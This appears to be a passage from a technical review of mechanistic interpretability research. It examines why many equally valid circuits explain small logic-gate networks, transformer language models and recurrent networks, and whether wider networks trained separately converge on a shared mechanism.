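*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites this growth as one reason to doubt that a recovered circuit identifies the underlying mechanism. But even the smallest networks had dozens of valid explanations, so identifiability fails without any growth. The growth increases how much further evidence a researcher would need to single out one explanation. Five or six well-chosen yes-or-no questions are enough for 38 explanations, while 910,000 require about twenty.

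The number of candidate circuits grew much faster than the number of valid explanations. There was about one valid explanation for every 27 subsets of connections at k = 2, and about one for every 1.2 million at k = 5. These ratios are rough because one circuit can contribute hundreds of explanations. A randomly chosen circuit is therefore much less likely to pass in the larger network, which makes passing by luck somewhat less of a concern but doesn't show that a circuit that passes is the only one.

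Such a short test should also produce many ties. A two-input gate has only four outputs to check, so there are only 16 possible truth tables. If 1.1 trillion subsets share those 16 tables, at least one table must be shared by about 69 billion subsets or more, though it need not be the correct one. Widening the network adds more candidate subsets, but the test still checks only four outputs.

The algorithm-first count needs a different comparison, because that search places values in units instead of choosing connections. If an algorithm has two intermediate values, and each hidden unit can hold either of them or neither, then going from 4 hidden units to 10 raises the number of possible placements from 81 to 59,049, or about 730-fold. That is not far above the observed 460-fold rise. With three intermediate values, the number of placements would rise 4,096-fold. So circuit-first explanations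 clearly become rarer among the candidates as networks widen, but it is much less clear that algorithm-first explanations do.

Two search settings also affect the totals. A sparsity cut-off removes circuits that keep too large a share of the connections, and it can exclude a larger proportion of subsets in small networks. For example, a limit of 70% of the connections would exclude 5% of the subsets at k = 2 but fewer than 1% at k = 5. A loss threshold sets how well a network must have learned its task to be analysed. A lenient threshold admits networks whose outputs lie close to the dividing line between 0 and 1, where cutting one connection is more likely to flip an answer. Neither setting is likely to account for a 24,000-fold rise, but both are reasons to treat the exact figures with caution.

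### What the extra explanations might be

Much of the rise could come from connections that hardly matter. If a connection can be kept or cut without changing any of the four answers, every valid circuit comes in two versions, one with the connection and one without. Fifteen such connections, each removable independently of the others, would turn one circuit into 32,768. That would exceed the whole increase between k = 2 and k = 5, and the k = 5 network has 30 more connections.

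Sun and Toneva point out that adding a variable that contributes nothing to the output leaves a faithful circuit faithful. The natural remedy is to accept only the smallest circuit, but they do not require this because earlier work showed that finding it is computationally intractable. An exhaustive search can find the smallest circuit in a tiny network, but even there size may not single out one circuit. The online post *How far can observation take us* repeated the XOR search in a network with two hidden layers of two tanh units and found that some circuits with perfect accuracy used the same units and the same number of connections, but different sets of connections.

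Labels could account for another part of the rise. If reversing "true" and "false" for a unit counts as a new interpretation, a circuit that uses all 4 hidden units can be labeled in 16 ways, and one that uses all 10 can be labeled in 1,024. That is a 64-fold increase, even though relabeling changes neither a circuit nor what it computes. The circuit-first totals count circuits and interpretations together, so they do not separate this effect from growth in the number of circuits.

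The third possibility is new algorithms, and the three-unit XOR network shows that these can occur. A 24,000-fold increase in explanations could include only a few additional algorithms, or none. To measure how much new algorithms contribute, a study would have to report the numbers of circuits, interpretations and algorithms separately at each width, and count circuits as the same if they differ only in connections that don't affect the output.

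A second study confirmed the direction of the trend. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, also used small networks trained on Boolean tasks, and examined which architecture and training choices lead to several equivalent circuits. Larger hidden layers significantly increased the number of equivalent circuits.

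The same study tried to make circuits unique by training sparser networks. L1 regularisation penalises the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which pushes many of them to zero. Orthogonalisation pushes the weight vectors of different units towards right angles, so that the units respond to different things. Both methods were only weakly correlated with uniqueness.

L1 regularisation could make a network simpler but lengthen its list of valid circuits, partly because of how circuits are counted. It pushes weights towards zero, and a connection with zero weight can be added to or removed from any circuit without effect. Ten such connections would give each valid circuit 1,024 versions unless the count ignored them.

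### Testing on more than four inputs

The 85 XOR circuits are functionally equivalent to the full network on four inputs. Testing them on more inputs might rule some out. *How far can observation take us* tried this on its small XOR networks, which have the same layout as the smallest networks in the size experiment. It added random noise to the inputs and also used inputs far outside the training range, such as (0, 10), for which the intended answer is still 1.

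Under noise, every circuit's outputs began to differ from the full network's, so none of the circuits was equivalent to it on all inputs. These differences did not show which circuit was best. Of the two leading circuits, one seemed to follow the full network's scores less closely but matched its final answers more often. The distant inputs did not distinguish between these two either.

The outcome also depended on the full network's training. The first network was trained on noisy inputs, which taught it roughly where the boundary between 0 and 1 should lie. A second network was trained on almost noise-free inputs, so nothing constrained its behaviour between and beyond the four corners. Its circuits differed more from one another, but their ranking varied between tests, with one circuit coping better with noise and another doing better on distant inputs. Some circuits gave the correct answer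 more often than the full network did.

That last result shows that it is unclear what a circuit should match. A circuit that computes XOR more accurately than the network on noisy inputs is a worse description of the network. Requiring a circuit to reproduce the full network's scores exactly would probably rule out almost every circuit smaller than the network itself. Researchers can choose a tolerance anywhere between requiring the right answer on four inputs and requiring the same score everywhere, and the number of valid circuits depends on that choice.

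Méloux and colleagues also searched part of a network trained to classify handwritten digits and found 3,209 valid circuits. The ambiguity is therefore not limited to truth-table tasks, where two binary digits allow only four possible inputs. Because this is a single count from part of one classifier, it does not help establish how the number of valid circuits changes with network size.

### Giving the network more to do

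Méloux and colleagues varied the duration of training and added noise, but multiple explanations of the logic-gate networks remained. Training a network on several gates at once did reduce the number of explanations per gate, up to four gates.

This experiment avoids the main difficulty with the size comparison because the number of candidate circuits for each gate stays at 262,144. In a network with two hidden layers of three units, the same 18 connections affect a gate's output no matter how many other gates the network learns. The number of circuits that passed still fell as gates were added, which points to a loss of spare capacity. The evidence is not conclusive, since each added gate also changes what the hidden layers are trained to do, but it supports the idea that unused capacity matters more than size.

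It also makes sense that the decline levelled off. On the four possible inputs, every logic gate with inputs A and B can be written as a weighted sum of A, B, A AND B, and a constant. XOR, for example, is A + B − 2(A AND B). Once the last hidden layer holds three independent quantities of this kind, which takes exactly three units, the network can compute any number of further gates by adding only output weights. Extra gates beyond the first few may therefore use up no more of the hidden layers' capacity.

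*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* also found that task complexity strongly predicted non-uniqueness. As tasks became simpler, circuits became increasingly redundant, which agrees with Méloux and colleagues that more circuits can perform an easier task. But the networks also collapsed to one causal pathway, which suggests the opposite, because the simplest tasks produced the fewest distinct routes from input to output.

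The two halves are compatible if a network with an easy task fills its spare units with partial copies of one mechanism. Many subsets of those copies would then count as valid circuits, even though the network has only one mechanism. A harder task would leave less room for copies and might require several mechanisms. The number of valid circuits would then fall as the number of mechanisms rose, and a researcher who used the number of circuits to estimate the number of mechanisms would get the direction of the change wrong.

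## Competing circuits inside language models

Language models are far too large for the exhaustive counts that Méloux and colleagues made in their logic-gate networks. GPT-2 Small, with 124 million parameters, has about 32,500 connections between its components, and so about 2^32,500 possible circuits. Researchers instead use search methods that return one circuit per run, then change something and search again. Repeated searches can show that a model has more than one circuit for a task, but not how many.

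The components of a transformer are attention heads, several of which run in parallel in each attention layer, and MLP blocks, which are ordinary layers of units. Each component adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, which later components read. An edge is a connection through which one component reads another's output, and a circuit here is a set of edges.

### Pushing circuits apart

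In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 Small for circuits that do the same task while sharing as few edges as possible. Their main task was indirect object identification, the task with John and Mary. They cut an edge by setting its signal to zero. They counted an answer as correct if the right name had a higher probability than the other name in the sentence, so guessing would score 50%.

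Their search adjusts the probability of keeping each edge so as to minimise

fidelity loss + λₛ × sparsity loss + λ꜀ × completeness loss + λₒ × overlap loss

The fidelity loss is low when the circuit alone gives the right answers, the sparsity loss is low when the circuit has few edges, and the completeness loss is low when the rest of the network fails without the circuit. The overlap loss adds up the probabilities of keeping edges from earlier circuits and divides by the total number of edges. An edge from an earlier circuit is kept only if it lowers the other losses by more than the overlap penalty. The λs set the weights of the losses.

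| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Accuracy of the circuit alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the network without the circuit | 46.2% | 45.8% |

The two circuits share 96 edges, or 4.1% of the 2,351 they use between them. Random circuits of these sizes would share about 46, so the overlap is small but about twice what chance predicts, though Chen and colleagues describe it as close to chance. On eight other tests, covering grammar and computer code, pairs of circuits shared between 5.1% and 11.0% of their edges, and every circuit scored at least 91%.

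Without the penalty, two runs that differed only in their random starting point shared 18.5% of their edges on the task with names. The search therefore tends to select certain edges, and it finds very different circuits mainly when a penalty steers it away from them. Circuits A and B differ much more in their edges than in their components. Each uses about 70% of the components, and 64.2% of the components used by either circuit are used by both.

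Chen and colleagues then ran the search 20 times. The circuits averaged 99.6% accuracy and used 7,382 different edges in total, but only 11 edges appeared in all 20. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that the circuits do not converge on a common core. However, the set of edges common to all circuits can only shrink as more circuits are compared, and 20 unrelated circuits would almost certainly have no edge in common. Unrelated circuits would also have used about 14,300 different edges, nearly twice as many. The common set stopped shrinking at the sixteenth circuit. These results fit a small common core plus highly variable edges better than they fit no core.

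How much the circuits vary also depends on how strict the test is. Using another search method, Edge Pruning, Chen and colleagues optimized circuits to match the full model's probabilities for every word in its vocabulary, and the least similar pair shared 34% of its edges. When they optimized circuits only to answer the task correctly, the least similar pair shared 6.4%. Two other methods returned different circuits after changes that should not matter. One method's circuits changed with the order in which it examined the attention heads within a layer, and the other's changed with the names in the prompts.

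### A core of three edges

Chen and colleagues searched the 11 common edges for the smallest subset that could still do the task. They found a subset of three edges that scored 86.7% by itself. The first edge runs from the input words to the first MLP block, the second from that block to an attention head in the eleventh layer, and the third from that head to the output.

The wiring suggests how such a small circuit could work. The second edge gives the head content to pass on, but no other edge supplies the information it would need to weight some words more than others, so it should weight them all equally. Every prompt contains the wrong name twice and the right name once. If the head lowers a word's score each time the word appears, the wrong name's score falls further, leaving the right name with the higher score. The circuit would then work by counting names, without using any information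 about who gave what to whom.

When Chen and colleagues removed any one of the three edges from the full model, accuracy stayed at 99.8% or above. Removing any two, or all three, reduced it to about 31%. This is puzzling because the edges form a chain, and cutting one link should break it. The edges must also matter outside the chain, or interact in some way that the chain does not explain.

The three edges together are harder to do without. When Chen and colleagues barred all three, the search found no circuit for the full task with more than 80% accuracy. It succeeded only after they split the prompts by the order of the names, so that the right answer was always the first person mentioned in one half and the second in the other. A circuit could therefore solve either half by position alone, without detecting which name is repeated. Splitting the task may have replaced it with two easier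 ones, so this experiment is weak evidence that the original task has no essential core.

A model can also use different mechanisms for different kinds of prompt. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) divided tasks into variants and used 600 prompts to find a circuit for each. Circuits found on one variant often failed on another. These mechanisms are parts of one explanation rather than rival explanations, as in a network that mixes the clock and pizza algorithms.

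### Why removing one circuit can break the task

Removing circuit A leaves 93% of circuit B's edges in place (1,193 of 1,289). Circuit B scores 100% by itself, but the network without circuit A scores only 46.2%.

The most likely cause is the small overlap between the circuits. Searches that excluded the three-edge core failed on the full task, so A and B probably both contain at least some of it. Removing A would then also remove those shared edges from B, and removing the core alone reduces the whole model's accuracy to 31%.

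Edges outside both circuits may also lower accuracy. Circuit B scores 100% when every other edge is set to zero, but when only A is removed, B's components also receive signals from about 30,000 edges that belong to neither circuit. Accuracy of 31% is well below chance, which means that without the core, the rest of the network tends to favour the repeated name.

The search also makes this result more likely, because the completeness loss favours circuits whose removal breaks the task. If A and B were independent mechanisms, removing either would leave the other working. A and B are better described as two sets of edges that are each sufficient for the task when all other edges are inactive.

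Removing a circuit is also a poor test of whether it is specific to a task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that removing one task's circuit damaged performance on an unrelated task about as much as removing the unrelated task's own circuit did. The circuits consisted largely of the same MLP blocks. Circuits made of individual neurons were more specific, but only a small fraction of the neurons in each example's circuit recurred across the task's examples.

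Setting signals to zero can disrupt a model without showing what information those signals carry. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) zeroed 12 neurons in the language model Qwen3-0.6B while it answered questions about capital cities. The right answer's lead over the alternative fell by 27%. But replacing the neurons' activations with those from other questions about capitals had almost no effect. The activations barely changed from question to question, so zeroing them disrupted the model without removing information about any particular capital.

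### Backups and circuits that coexist

Chen and colleagues review earlier research on backup attention heads in GPT-2. These heads do little until someone removes the heads that normally supply the name, and then they take over. Other researchers found that later components can compensate for the loss of an important head or even a whole layer. Researchers call this self-repair, or the hydra effect.

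A backup can hide the importance of a component, because removing that component changes the output less than expected. But the backup is nearly inactive in the undamaged model, so it is not a second working mechanism there. Coexisting circuits would both contribute to the answer in normal operation.

Chen and colleagues argue that their circuits coexist in this sense. Their main test cannot establish this because it runs each circuit alone, which means cutting about 96% of the model's edges. This damages the model far more than removing a few heads, and it might activate components that are normally almost inactive. To demonstrate coexistence, experimenters would have to measure how much each circuit contributes while the rest of the model works normally.

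Earlier work on Llama-2 7B, reviewed in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, provides better evidence for coexisting pathways. While that model reasons step by step, several pathways write the answer into the residual stream at the same time. Each draws on a different part of the text: the question, the worked examples, or the reasoning produced so far.

### The combinatorial argument

Chen and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect many circuits in a large model. It has four premises:

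1. The model's output scores are a sum of contributions from its edges, and cutting an edge removes its contribution.
2. On the task's prompts, each edge contributes nearly the same amount whichever other edges are present.
3. There are so many possible circuits that some with few edges in common must have nearly equal total contributions.
4. The model's preferred answer leads every other answer by at least some margin γ, and each circuit's scores stay within γ/2 of the full model's.

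If the last premise holds, the circuit gives the same answer as the model, because the leading score cannot fall by as much as γ/2 and no other score can rise by as much as γ/2.

The third premise rests on a count. If a model has E edges, the number of circuits with s edges is the binomial coefficient C(E, s). A circuit's effect on N prompts, with m output scores for each, is a list of D = N × m numbers. If no edge contributes more than B to any score, each number lies between −sB and sB. Rounding the numbers to a grid of spacing δ gives at most

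K = (⌈2sB/δ⌉ + 1)^D

possible results, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. When there are more circuits than results, at least two circuits must share one, and their effects then differ by at most δ. To guarantee a pair with little overlap, the average number of circuits per result must also exceed the number that could overlap heavily with any one circuit.

The proof counts one edge for each attention head and each MLP block, so a model with L layers and H heads per layer has E = L(H + 1) edges. The number of possible circuits grows exponentially with E, while the number of prompts and scores does not depend on the model's size. Different circuits should therefore produce the same scores more often in larger models. The same reasoning applies to the small networks, where 1.1 trillion subsets of connections had to share 16 truth tables. In this argument, superposition means that all the contributions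 add up in the same residual stream.

The assumption that each edge makes a fixed contribution is doubtful. It may hold after small changes, but these circuits omit about 96% of the edges. It also fits poorly with the three-edge core. If those edges contributed separately, removing the third should usually lower accuracy further, but accuracy barely changed after the second was removed.

A larger problem is that the count does not establish the conclusion. Two circuits with the same result can both differ from the full model. The proof assumes that the circuits' scores stay close to the model's, but that is most of what has to be proved.

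The count also stops guaranteeing collisions as the number of prompts grows. By the proof's formula, GPT-2 Small has 12 × 13 = 156 edges and at most about 10⁴⁷ circuits. Suppose we track only the scores of the two names and round each to one of ten values. One prompt then has 100 possible results, and 24 prompts have 10⁴⁸, which is more than the number of circuits. The graph in the experiments has far more edges, so it would take more prompts to exceed its number of circuits. Prompts built from the same few templates plausibly have similar effects, which would make the number of independent quantities much smaller than D, but this would have to be measured. For now, the searches are better evidence of multiple circuits than the theorem is.

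### Groups of neurons that change an answer

Yavuz avoided the limits of search by studying groups of neurons small enough to test every subset. A group of 12 neurons has 4,096 subsets. The models, Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, come from three different families.

Each question required two steps, such as going from the Eiffel Tower to France and from France to Paris. Yavuz recorded the 12 neurons' activations while the model answered the first step alone, then copied them into its run on the full question. In 28 of 32 cases, this made the model rank the intermediate answer, such as France, above the final one. Copying the activations of random groups of 12 neurons never had this effect.

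Changing the answer rarely required the whole group, and the smallest subset that changed it had between one and eight neurons. Of the questions where the full group changed the answer, two subsets with no shared neurons could each change it on 3 of 10 for Qwen, 7 of 10 for Llama and 7 of 8 for Gemma.

Two non-overlapping sets of neurons can each be enough to overturn a model's right answer without being different mechanisms, because the neurons' effects may simply add up. Suppose each of 12 neurons reduces the right answer's lead by 1 point. If the lead is 5.5 points, any six neurons can overturn the answer, so the 12 can be split into two sets that each work. If the lead is 6.5 points, seven neurons are needed, and any two sets of seven must overlap. Each neuron has the same effect in both cases, so whether two separate sets exist depends only on the size of the lead.

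The data broadly fit this explanation. The sum of the neurons' individual effects, reduced by about a fifth, accounted for 84% to 90% of the variation between subsets. Separate subsets existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the lead was below 4 points, but in only 4 of the 13 where it was higher. Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing the results for Qwen, and so treats this comparison as exploratory.

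The experiment also measures what can change an answer, which may not be what normally produces it. Copying activations from an unrelated two-step question substantially reduced the lead too, so part of the effect is general disruption.

### Different edges, same computation

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* used a copying task to test whether circuits with different edges do different things. The model reads five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and the first five again, and should then continue with the target. The researchers sorted the words into four bands by their frequency in Pythia's training text, and added a control condition that drew from all four. They extracted three circuits per condition in each of five Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, for 75 in total. They cut an edge by replacing its signal with the one from a prompt that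 lacked the repetition.

Circuits from different bands had different edges, but circuits from repeated searches within one band differed almost as much. Edge overlap was only 1.3 to 3.2 percentage points higher within a band than between bands.

If the model used different mechanisms for common and rare words, edges found on one frequency band should help mainly with that band. The researchers started with the edges shared by all five conditions (the strict core), added a band's own edges, and measured how much accuracy rose. The average gain on other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on the band itself, depending on the model. In every model above 70 million parameters, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the strict core and the full circuit.

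The 81–97% figures probably come from adding every edge outside the core, including many that most bands share, although the paper defines them as covering only the edges unique to one band. The reported gains equal the whole gap between the core and the full circuit, which is 76 percentage points in the largest model, yet the paper also reports that edges unique to one band contribute almost nothing. The high rate of transfer is less surprising if shared edges were included, but it still shows that whole circuits work across bands, which matters more for deciding whether the bands share a mechanism.

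Transfer was not always complete. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on the two more common bands, but circuits from the common bands scored only 71.7% on the rarer ones. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* attributes the difference to the larger size of the circuits for rare words, which contain most of the edges in the circuits for common words.

The researchers also ran interchange interventions between bands. In models with 160 million or more parameters, the output followed the copied state at least 94% of the time. The interventions worked best in late layers, where the state may already contain the answer, so they do not rule out different ways of computing it in earlier layers.

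A control experiment makes the result more convincing. The researchers trained small transformers to either copy a word from the prompt or ignore the prompt and use a memorised table, depending on a cue. Direct removal tests confirmed that six of the networks used different groups of components for the two rules. Their circuits overlapped by 21% between rules and 79% within a rule, and the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. The method can therefore detect two mechanisms when they exist, at least in small networks built for the purpose. A smaller repeat of the main study, on choosing between "is" and "are", also found high transfer between bands.

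*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* concludes that the search is unstable and that several circuits can be equally valid, but does not claim that the models contain separate parallel pathways. Similarly, circuits A and B both answer every test prompt correctly, so their scores don't show whether they use one mechanism or two. Prompts on which they disagree, such as sentences that mention both people twice, would be more informative.

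### Does non-uniqueness grow with model size?

Chen and colleagues repeated their experiment on Pythia-160M. The 20 circuits for the task with names had 39 edges in common, out of 11,470 in total. They were more than twice as large as those in GPT-2 and averaged only 79.6% accuracy. The variety is therefore not limited to GPT-2, but the result does not show a trend with model size, because the two models have similar parameter counts and the same number of layers and heads. When Chen and colleagues write that non-uniqueness grows "at scale", they mean that it grows with the number of circuits discovered.

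The copying study covers a twentyfold range of sizes and does show a trend.

| Pythia model | Edges in the full graph | Overlap between repeated searches | Share of circuit accuracy that the strict core retains | Transfer between bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 1,324 | 80% | 71% | 81% |
| 160M | 11,467 | 59% | 67% | 93% |
| 410M | 80,581 | 45% | 53% | 96% |
| 1B | 10,009 | 48% | 45% | 94% |
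| 1.4B | 80,581 | 39% | 14% | 97% |

In larger models, the circuits found by repeated searches overlapped less in their edges, but circuits still transferred well between bands. We would expect this if larger models had more interchangeable routes for the same computation. The result is not evidence that larger models contain more mechanisms, and the overlap between three searches does not measure how many circuits a model has.

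Overlap fell partly because the circuits kept a smaller share of the edges, 31% in the smallest model and 3% in the largest. Random circuits of those sizes would overlap by about 18% and 1%. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* also warns that five models are too few to separate the effects of size, graph structure and task performance. The smallest model is a particular problem because it often failed at copying.

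Two comparisons hold graph size roughly constant. The 410M and 1.4B models have the same number of layers and heads, and the 160M and 1B models have graphs of similar size. In both pairs, the larger model had less overlap and a weaker core, so the number of edges cannot fully explain the difference. However, the researchers chose a separate pruning threshold for each model, and in both pairs the larger model's threshold was about 2.5 times as high. The larger model's circuits also matched the full model less closely. Harsher pruning could make repeated searches disagree more even if model size had no effect, so a fair comparison would require equally faithful circuits at every model size.

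## Whether larger networks trained separately reach the same mechanism

In the best evidence so far, wider networks trained from different random starting weights tend to resemble one another more than narrow ones do, which suggests that their mechanisms are more alike too. Widening a logic-gate network multiplied the number of valid explanations thousands of times, but these were all explanations of a single network, so the result doesn't show that separately trained wide networks learn different mechanisms.

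Much of this evidence comes from recurrent networks. Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained 3,400 of them on four tasks from neuroscience:

- Flip-flop: remember the last positive or negative pulse on each of several channels.
- Delayed discrimination: say which of two pulses, separated by a delay, was larger.
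- Sine wave generation: produce a wave of a requested frequency.
- Path integration: track a position from a stream of speeds and directions.

They trained 50 networks in each of 68 conditions and stopped each one soon after its error reached a threshold set for the task, so the networks they compared performed about equally well.

### Three measures of difference

To compare the weights of two networks, Huang and colleagues reorder the units of one to match the other as closely as possible. They then measure the distance as the square root of the summed squared differences between the recurrent weights. Reordering removes differences that come only from the order of the units, but not those from the sign flips that tanh units allow, so a network and its sign-flipped copy count as different.

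Of the three measures, Dynamical Similarity Analysis, which compares the networks' dynamics, comes closest to comparing mechanisms. For each network, it fits a linear rule that predicts the next step of activity from the preceding steps. It then rotates or reflects one network's rule to bring it as close as possible to the other's, and the remaining difference is the distance between them. A network that stores a memory by holding its activity constant will have a different rule from one that stores it in a repeating cycle.

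For the behavioural measure, Huang and colleagues tested the networks on unfamiliar inputs by doubling the length of each trial (or, in delayed discrimination, of the delay), then calculated the standard deviation of the 50 networks' errors. A small standard deviation means that the networks did about equally well or badly, though they might still have made different mistakes.

### Width with and without a control

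Extra width can change how a network learns as well as how much it can represent. In a wide network, many small changes to the weights can add up to a large change in the output. Training can then succeed while leaving the internal features close to their random starting point, in which case separately trained networks keep the differences they started with.

Huang and colleagues separated this effect from that of width itself by using maximal update parameterization, which rescales the output, the initial weights and the learning rate with width so that the features change by roughly the same amount in networks of any size. With feature learning held constant, networks with 256 units were more similar to one another than networks with 64 units were, in weights, dynamics and behaviour, on all four tasks. A finer series of widths from 32 to 512 on the flip-flop task showed the same trend.

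The control was imperfect for delayed discrimination, where wider networks still learned slightly more lazily. Lazier learning should have made their dynamics differ more, but they differed less, so the imperfection does not explain the result.

Without the control, wider networks still agreed more in weights and dynamics on three of the four tasks. On the fourth, flip-flop, feature learning collapsed in the widest networks and their dynamics diverged, so lazy learning can reverse the effect of width.

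| Change | Dynamics | Weights | Behaviour on longer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider network, feature learning held constant | More alike | More alike | More alike |
| Stronger feature learning | More alike | Less alike | Less alike |
| Harder task | More alike | Less alike | More alike |
| Low-rank or sparsity penalty | More alike | More alike | More alike |

The weight result in the first row is the weakest, because some or all of the apparent convergence could come from how Huang and colleagues compare networks of different sizes. They divide the distance between two weight matrices by the number of entries. For n × n matrices whose entries differ by a typical fixed amount, the distance grows in proportion to n and the number of entries grows as n², so the normalised distance shrinks as 1/n. Two unrelated random matrices would therefore seem four times closer at width 256 than at width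 64. The initial weights in the controlled networks are larger at greater widths, but even allowing for that, unrelated matrices would seem at least twice as close.

The result for dynamics does not have this problem, but it shows only that the networks' dynamics are more alike, not that they are the same. Huang and colleagues estimated a noise floor by comparing two sets of trajectories from a single network. In the 128-unit networks where they made this check, the distances between separately trained networks were about ten times larger than the noise floor.

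An average distance also does not show how many mechanisms a group of networks contains. Suppose networks with the same mechanism are at distance 0 and networks with different mechanisms are at distance 1. If a large group is split evenly between two mechanisms, the average distance is 0.5, and if the split is 90 to 10, it is 0.18. An even split would also give 0.18 if the two mechanisms were more similar, at distance 0.36 instead of 1.

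For delayed discrimination, *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* found that some networks of only 20 to 50 units held the first pulse in nearly stationary activity, while others held it in repeating cycles. Huang and colleagues leave for future work whether width changes the proportions of these types.

### Harder tasks and the contravariance principle

Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins proposed that as a task becomes harder, the networks that can do it should become less varied, which they call the contravariance principle. They reason that a harder task imposes more constraints, and fewer solutions satisfy them all.

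Huang and colleagues tested the principle by adding input and output channels, lengthening the delay in delayed discrimination, or requiring the network to report the size of the difference between the two pulses as well as its sign. Each change made the networks' dynamics and behaviour more alike, as the principle predicts, but made their weights less alike. They suggest that harder tasks force stronger feature learning, which moves the weights farther from where they started.

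Adding channels may exaggerate the support for the principle. A network with 32 flip-flop channels has to keep 32 separate outputs correct, so the task determines much more of what its 128 units do than it would with three channels. The other two changes are a fairer test, although Huang and colleagues made them on a single task.

The principle compares tasks, so it doesn't cover the claim that concerns larger networks, which compares networks of different widths on one task. Applying its reasoning to width would suggest the opposite of what Huang and colleagues found, because widening a network can only add possible solutions.

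Harder tasks and greater width both made the dynamics of separately trained networks more alike, although a harder task reduces a network's spare capacity and extra width increases it. Spare capacity alone therefore cannot predict how much separately trained networks differ, even if it helps explain why a single network has so many valid circuits.

### Penalties on rank and weights

Huang and colleagues also tried two penalties that simplify the weights. One adds the sum of the recurrent matrix's singular values to the training error, which lowers the matrix's effective rank. The other, L1 regularisation, pushes many weights towards zero. Both made the networks more alike in all three respects on all four tasks.

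The agreement in weights is again less informative than it looks, because both penalties shrink the weights, and halving every weight in two networks also halves the distance between them. The dynamics result is better evidence. It shows that lowering effective rank during training can reduce variation across networks, but not that raising the nominal rank would increase it, since training may leave the extra rank unused.

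L1 regularisation also illustrates why the two kinds of non-uniqueness need separate tests. It made separately trained recurrent networks more alike, but in the earlier study of small Boolean networks it was only weakly correlated with having a unique circuit.

*Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (Huang and Rajan, 2026) recommends larger networks, regularisation or harder tasks for researchers looking for a mechanism common to many networks. It recommends smaller networks or lazy learning for modelling differences between individual animals.

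### Do representations converge with scale?

According to the hypothesis of convergence with scale, models represent their inputs more similarly to one another as they get larger. Huang and colleagues cite several studies of vision and language models that support this hypothesis, and present their own result as extending it from representations to dynamics.

Their measurements of representations, however, do not show the same pattern. They used singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA), which keeps the strongest directions of each network's activity and finds the best linear match between them. Greater width, harder tasks, stronger feature learning and regularisation did not consistently raise this similarity. Huang and colleagues consider this unsurprising, because SVCCA treats each moment as a separate data point and so misses how activity changes over time, which is how a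 recurrent network computes. This is a reasonable defence of their choice of measure, but it also means that comparing dynamics and comparing representations can lead to different conclusions about the same networks, so neither comparison can replace the other.

Theory also gives reasons for caution, since Braun and colleagues' linear networks could compute the same function with almost unrelated representations. If large models look alike because training gives them all small weights, their similarity reflects the training as much as the task. Theiss and colleagues proved that extra units in ReLU networks widen the range of possible representations, so if wider networks converge, it must be because training selects similar ones.

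In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) looked for shared directions that affect a language model's output, rather than relying on overall similarity. He compared how six models from four families, from GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) to Qwen2.5 (32 billion), choose between singular and plural verbs. In a late layer of each model, he found a single direction in the activations that largely controlled the choice. His score was the probability that the model preferred plural verbs more strongly after a plural subject than after a singular one, so guessing would give 0.5. Keeping only this direction left the score at 0.91 or higher, while removing it cut the score to 0.25 or lower.

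Schiffman then compared where the same sentences fell along each model's direction. Correlations were 0.92 to 0.97 among the three GPT-2 models and 0.62 to 0.94 between families. Any two directions that separate singular from plural sentences will correlate to some degree. But the correlations stayed positive after he controlled for the grammatical number of the subject and of any distracting noun, which suggests that the models share more than the singular-plural distinction.

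He found a more complicated shared structure on the task with John and Mary. In each model, a linear map predicted how the state at the end of the sentence would change when he altered the state at the repeated name. A model's own map explained 77% of the change on average. Another model's map explained 60% after he aligned the two models' activations, and none when he scrambled the alignment. Sun and Toneva found little congruity between GPT-2 and Pythia on this task, but they compared activations more broadly. Two models can share the few directions that determine an answer while differing in most others.

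These results show agreement between models of very different sizes, but not that agreement *increases* with size. The smallest GPT-2 model already had the verb direction, and the larger models also differed in architecture and training data. The evidence for a trend comes mostly from much smaller networks, including the recurrent networks and the bilinear digit classifiers of Pearce and colleagues. The classifiers' leading eigenvectors generally matched better in larger models.

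### Why training reaches few of the solutions that capacity permits

More possible solutions need not mean more solutions in practice, because training does not choose among them at random. Qian and Pehlevan (2026), in *Efficiency and Robustness Partition the Solution Space for Memory in Recurrent Networks*, demonstrate this on a task simple enough to analyse mathematically. A linear recurrent network receives a number z as a brief pulse and must output the same number after a delay τ. With input weights b, recurrent weights W and output weights c, the network solves the task exactly when

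cᵀe^(W − I)τ b = 1

where the exponential describes how activity evolves during the delay. A network with 100 units has 10,200 weights, and the task imposes only this one equation on them.

The simplest solution stores the number along a single direction. If c has length 1, this solution has W = αccᵀ and b = βc. Activity along c then decays at the rate 1 − α, so the output after the delay is βe^(−(1 − α)τ) times z. With α = 0.9 and τ = 10, the network gets the right answer if β is about 2.7. The recurrent matrix has rank 1 regardless of the number of units.

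A very different solution passes the signal along a chain of units, amplifying it so that it peaks near the moment of the response. This solution needs high rank and large weights but much less activity. Qian and Pehlevan prove that total activity is at least τ/N for a network of N units, and that a suitable chain comes within a constant factor of this limit. A wide network can therefore solve the task with far less activity than any narrow one, so the extra units allow new kinds of solution.

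Gradient descent does not find these solutions. Qian and Pehlevan show, under some assumptions, that training from small initial weights leads to a rank-1 solution like the first one. This is an example of simplicity bias, the tendency of training to favour simple solutions, here those with small weights and low rank. If training favours the same solution at every width, widening the network adds alternatives that training never reaches.

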